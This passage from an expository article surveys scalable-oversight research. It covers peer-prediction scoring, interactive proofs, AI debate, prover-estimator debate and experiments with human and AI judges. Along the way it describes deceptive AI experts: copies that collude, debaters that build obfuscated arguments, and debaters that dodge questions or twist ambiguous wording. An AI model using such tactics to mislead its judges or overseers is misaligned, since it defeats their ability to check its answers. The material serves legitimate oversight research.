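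These results don't show that a user could rely on the method for a single decision. Qiu and colleagues measured how often an honest copy of a model scored higher than a deceptive copy on the same question, and found rates from 44% to 81% across various pairs of models. A user who always chose the higher-scoring answer would fall short of 90% accuracy even if honest answers were always right. Scores averaged over thousands of questions are more reliable, so the method is better suited to choosing or training an expert than to settling one question.

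How well the method works also depends on the subject. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The method therefore did well in mathematics, where users often have other ways to check, but gave almost no guidance in the humanities, where they have fewer.

The theory covers only an expert who deceives alone. In one experiment with four copies of a model, the scoring penalized a single deceptive copy but rewarded deception when two or three copies were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Della Penna also leaves collusion unsolved.

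Experts who never communicate can cause the same trouble. In the running example, every expert gains by recommending what the user already favors, so their answers will match, and a predictor who doesn't know the user's opinion can use each answer to predict the next. AI systems trained on the same data may also make the same mistakes. If all the experts swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would be just as useful for predicting one another, and a predictor used to the swap would give them the same scores. The user would need at least a few questions with known answers to notice the swap.

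The method also gives experts no reason to report something that only they know. If only one surgeon has measured the patient's corneas, revealing the result doesn't help anyone predict another surgeon's answer. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group so that no expert can be sure of being the only one who knows something. For example, if a second clinic also measured the corneas, the first surgeon's report would help predict the second's. Qiu and colleagues suggest the same for collusion, but describe both remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

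## What can still be achieved when all four conditions hold

In the hard case, the user can't rely on asking, learning, checking or deciding alone. But the user may still be able to reach a correct decision by questioning experts in a way that makes false answers hard to defend. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this works for some questions with an exact mathematical form. AI safety researchers have since tried to extend it to questions that only human judgment can settle.

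### A weak verifier and a powerful prover

An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with very little. The prover makes a claim, and the verifier asks questions, chosen partly at random, before accepting or rejecting it. The rules must ensure that the prover can almost always convince the verifier if the claim is true, but almost never if it is false, whatever the prover says.

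The parts of an interactive proof match the four conditions, and removing any of them makes the verifier's task trivial.

| Condition | In an interactive proof | Without it, the verifier can |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-indifferent expert | The prover may send any message | Ask for the answer and believe it |
| Short time budget | The verifier can take only a limited number of steps | Work through every case |
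| Complex domain | The verifier can't settle the question alone in that many steps | Solve it without the prover |
| High accuracy bar | The verifier may be wrong only rarely | Toss a coin |

The verifier can increase its accuracy with little extra work by repeating the conversation with new random questions. If a false claim passes one conversation a third of the time, it will pass ten independent conversations in a row about once in 59,000 tries.

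But asking questions helps the verifier only if it tolerates some chance of accepting a false claim. If it could never accept one, any conversation that ended in acceptance would itself be a certificate. The prover could write that conversation down and hand it over, and the verifier could check it without asking anything.

### Confirming a count without counting

IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of those a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One PSPACE question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Around 1990, computer scientists proved that the two classes are the same, so a prover can convince a verifier of the answer to any PSPACE question in a conversation of manageable length.

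This also covers an expert who says that no exam timetable works but has no short certificate for that claim. The expert can instead prove that the number of valid timetables is zero.

A tiny version shows how to prove a count. A school will hold two exams, each on Monday or Tuesday, and wants at least one on Monday. Let *x* be 1 if the first exam is on Monday and 0 if it is on Tuesday, and let *y* do the same for the second. The expression

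x + y − xy

equals 1 for a valid timetable and 0 for an invalid one. Adding up its values for all four timetables therefore gives the number of valid ones, which is three. The user can confirm the count without adding up all four values, by trying numbers that don't correspond to any timetable:

1. The expert adds the expression for y = 0 to the expression for y = 1 and sends the resulting formula in *x*. The user checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed count.
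2. The user picks a random *x* from 0 to 99, such as 7, and works out the formula's value there. The expert sends a formula in *y* for the original expression with x = 7. The user checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to the value from the first formula.
3. The user picks a random *y*, such as 3, and compares the second formula's value with the original expression.

| | Honest expert, who says 3 | Dishonest expert, who says 4 |
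|---|---|---|
| Formula in *x* | x + 1 | 2x + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Value at x = 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Formula in *y* | 7 − 6y | 7 + y |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 + 8 = 15 |
| Value at y = 3 | −11 | 10 |
| Original expression at x = 7, y = 3 | −11 | −11 |

The dishonest expert has to send a false formula to pass the first check. The false and true formulas both describe straight lines, and two different lines meet at most once, so the formulas have at most a 1% chance of agreeing at a random *x*. If they disagree, the expert has to defend another false number in the next round, with the same small chance of avoiding detection. Over both rounds, the expert gets away with the lie at most about 2% of the time.

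With only four timetables, the user could do the count directly. With 60 exams there are 2^60 timetables, too many to check one by one, but the conversation still takes only 60 rounds. The user needs to draw random numbers from a larger range, and the formulas stay short if each exam appears in only a few rules.

### Why debate uses a second expert

The last step worked because the school's rule is a formula that can be evaluated at x = 7, but a person's judgment about whether surgery is worth the risk has no such formula. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) think it implausible that these methods can extend to human judgment, because someone would essentially have to "read the code" behind that judgment.

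*How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every procedure that relies on outside judgments. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the verifier may have to check them all.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding a second expert. Two AI systems give their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

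In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each debater has picked the objection most likely to win.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some large limit. In a small version, suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She has to say how many are in each half, and claims 15 from 1 to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob points to the second half, which really has 10. Alice splits that range again, Bob again points to the half with the false count, and after at most seven splits they reach a single number. Alice might have to claim that 57 is prime, which the judge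 can refute by dividing it by 3.

If the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. Unlike the single-prover result, this still holds when the judge's verdicts come from a source that nobody can inspect, such as a person. The theorem defines the right answer by the judge's verdict on the last small claim, so it doesn't account for a judge who gets confused. It also assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

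### When neither expert can find the flaw

Bob could win the debate about primes only because he knew which half contained the false count. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which nobody knows where the mistake is. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors, which are far harder to find. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has factors picks some number X and claims first that no prime factor is smaller than X, and second that none is larger. At least one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one is false without learning something about the factors.

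If the debaters keep splitting the range, nearly every piece they examine contains no factor. The honest debater can only say that each piece has a small chance of being the wrong one. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side says probably contains a flaw and the other says probably doesn't.

As with the expert's million records, a judge who checks random steps of an argument will probably miss a single fatal flaw. But if the argument fails only when many steps are wrong, the judge will soon find a wrong one. Barnes and Christiano think judges can trust only arguments that are short enough to search or that still hold when a few steps are wrong.

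They doubt that the RSA example would fool a judge, because the honest debater might explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. But they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, a debater picks a claim that would support the desired answer and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

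Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them had about 30 parts each, with less than half of the detail filled in, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to favor the honest side. Barnes and Christiano think experts can often be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident.

The problem arises because the debaters' computing power is limited, which makes the question complex for them too, at least in the form in which they have to argue about it. The guarantee for such debaters shrinks from PSPACE to MA, a class close to NP in which the verifier reads one written proof and may use random numbers to check it.

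### Asking the second expert for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the second debater has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each part is true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

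In the factoring example, suppose Alice divides the possible values of the smaller prime factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains it. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that 90% is too low for some range, she earns

(1 if the claim is true, otherwise 0) − 0.9

If she can only guess, she earns 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. And she can't profit from a flaw she can't find, so Bob's overall verdict that the number has factors stands.

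The full protocol keeps breaking the part that Alice picks into smaller parts, and a human judges only the last one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice uses few parts at each step, Bob can find good enough probabilities with computing power comparable to hers. Each extra part multiplies their estimate of Bob's work by roughly eight.

The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Imagine that all ten of Alice's claims are true and that her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob could still say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance. He would then be wrong by only 10 percentage points about each part but completely wrong about the conclusion. To rule this out, the honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each part by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most

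ρ × ε

The argument with ten necessary parts has a ρ of 10. If a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is only 4.

An honest expert whose only arguments are fragile will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they see no way to tell a fragile argument from an obfuscated one. Like the debates Bowman described, the protocol favors precision over recall. But the user still has to decide about surgery even if the only correct argument is fragile.

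The original main theorem defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the six authors found and corrected in the 2026 revision. The guarantee against false claims also holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol could still fail on the question a particular user asks.

### Picking a random part to check

Li and colleagues removed that last weakness in October 2026. In their protocol, Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks one part at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters, and the debate continues on that part.

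Their example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers in a field support it. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 papers support it, a single error would change the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he can object that the argument is too sensitive.

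Each paper's support may depend on another majority of 99 smaller claims, and so on. The numbers below assume that the chance of following the lie is a quarter at each level.

| Levels | Chance that one run exposes a lie | Runs needed for a 90% chance | Smallest claims in the full argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 9 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 36 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 147 | 970,299 |

Each run ends with one human judgment. If each judgment takes a minute, the runs for a two-level argument fit into the hour that the user has in the running example. A three-level argument would need almost two and a half hours, and an hour of runs would expose a lie in it only 61% of the time. Penalties could help, as they did with audits. An expert with a 1 in 64 chance of exposure has no reason to lie if the penalty is more than 63 times what the lie would earn.

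Honesty is each debater's best strategy in this protocol, whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question separately. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgment is by asking for it. With *d* levels, the number of judgments must grow roughly as ρ to the power *d*. A faster method would have to use more information about how people judge.

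*How to Avoid Debate* shows that a single expert can be enough under a similar condition. The paper argues that debate may be unrealistic because it needs two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. Its method works if the result stays the same when a small share of the human judgments change. If that share is 1%, the verifier needs on the order of 100 judgments, even if the full procedure would use a million. But everyone has to agree on the full procedure in advance. A legal contract with one ruinous clause also wouldn't meet the condition, because changing the judgment about that clause could change the result.

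Both methods treat the human's answers as correct. Zhang and colleagues instead allow for a person who sometimes makes mistakes while checking. Suppose a correctly performed check lets a false claim pass with probability at most *q*, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least *c*. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − c(1 − q)

If each check exposes a false claim half the time, a person who performs 98% of checks correctly can require four passed checks and accept a false claim at most 10% of the time. A true claim that the AI defends adequately will pass all four at least 92% of the time.

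Weak checks work much less well. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organizer checks whether a conference schedule meets one randomly chosen requirement. With 20 requirements and one conflict, each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict. The same person would need 46 passed checks, more than the 20 it takes to check every requirement. The guarantee for a correct schedule would fall to 39%, because every extra check is another chance to make a mistake, and people make more mistakes when they are tired.

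### How human judges did

The informal debates that led Barnes and colleagues to set their 90% target were unreliable, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. The team gives no error rate. They had first planned to show transcripts to online workers, but switched to judges who could question the debaters.

Dishonest debaters avoided the weak parts of their arguments. In a debate about melting icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice had uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. When the team required debaters to focus on one specific claim, dishonest debaters interpreted its ambiguous wording in whichever way suited them. The team then let each debater question copies of the other that couldn't communicate with each other, so that a debater who kept changing the meaning would give inconsistent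 answers. This seemed to help, but it didn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Michael and colleagues had more success with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who is assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. The debaters and consultants were people, mostly from New York University's debate team.

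| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judges' accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Judges' average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

A judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped immediately would have scored −1. After the penalty for extra rounds, consultancy scored worse than this baseline and debate scored slightly better. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge never extracted the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

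An accuracy of 84% is still lower than the running example requires. Some questions were ambiguous or had incorrect recorded answers, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect process would have reached only about 92.5%. Judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, and found no clear difference in accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers, so judges needed less protection from it. With skilled human experts, debate became more accurate and consultancy became less accurate. Bowman described a similar trend when his colleagues trained copies of Claude 2 to win debates. The dishonest side became more persuasive, but the judge, another copy of Claude 2, still became more accurate.

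The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Across all its conditions, 507 people judged claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. When the researchers combined the votes of small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

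The gain is encouraging because many judges had to abandon a false belief, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. In the debate and group-discussion conditions, judgments with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the judgments.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were weaker than the debaters but already knew most of the answers, so the domain was not very complex for them. GPT-5.2's result is therefore poor evidence that debate works in the hard case.

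An ordinary adviser who is usually right can be hard to improve on. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. People who could talk to GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time.

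In the main experiment, 106 people spent several weeks on 48 such questions. They could see GPT-4's answers and had time to research online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up, but these gave no overall advantage. People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

### Which conditions the experiments imposed

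| Experiment | Expert's incentive | Time | What made the question hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues' informal debates | One debater honest, one dishonest | About an hour | Confusing physics concepts |
| Michael and colleagues | Experts win by persuading the judge of an assigned answer | No clock, but a charge for each extra round | The judge couldn't see the story |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Assigned answers | About 600 words of debate | Unfamiliar facts |
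| Recchia and colleagues' main experiment | No assigned side | Several weeks for 48 questions | Specialist knowledge |

Only the OpenAI team required high accuracy, and it did so after the informal debates had failed. The other experiments compared the judges' accuracy with a baseline. The physics debates came closest to the hard case, because the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment could have understood the text but didn't have access to it.

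None of the debate experiments let the experts choose which answer to defend. An indifferent expert, who cares only about winning, would choose the answer more likely to win. If the correct answer had an 84% chance of winning on every question, two such experts would both defend it whenever they knew it, and the user in the running example would decide correctly about 97% of the time. But if the judges' mistakes all came from the same 16% of questions, the experts would learn to give the wrong answer to those, and the user's accuracy would stay below the required level.

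Michael and colleagues found both kinds of mistakes among those they examined. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing sides, which might not happen again on the same question. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, which could mislead the next judge too.
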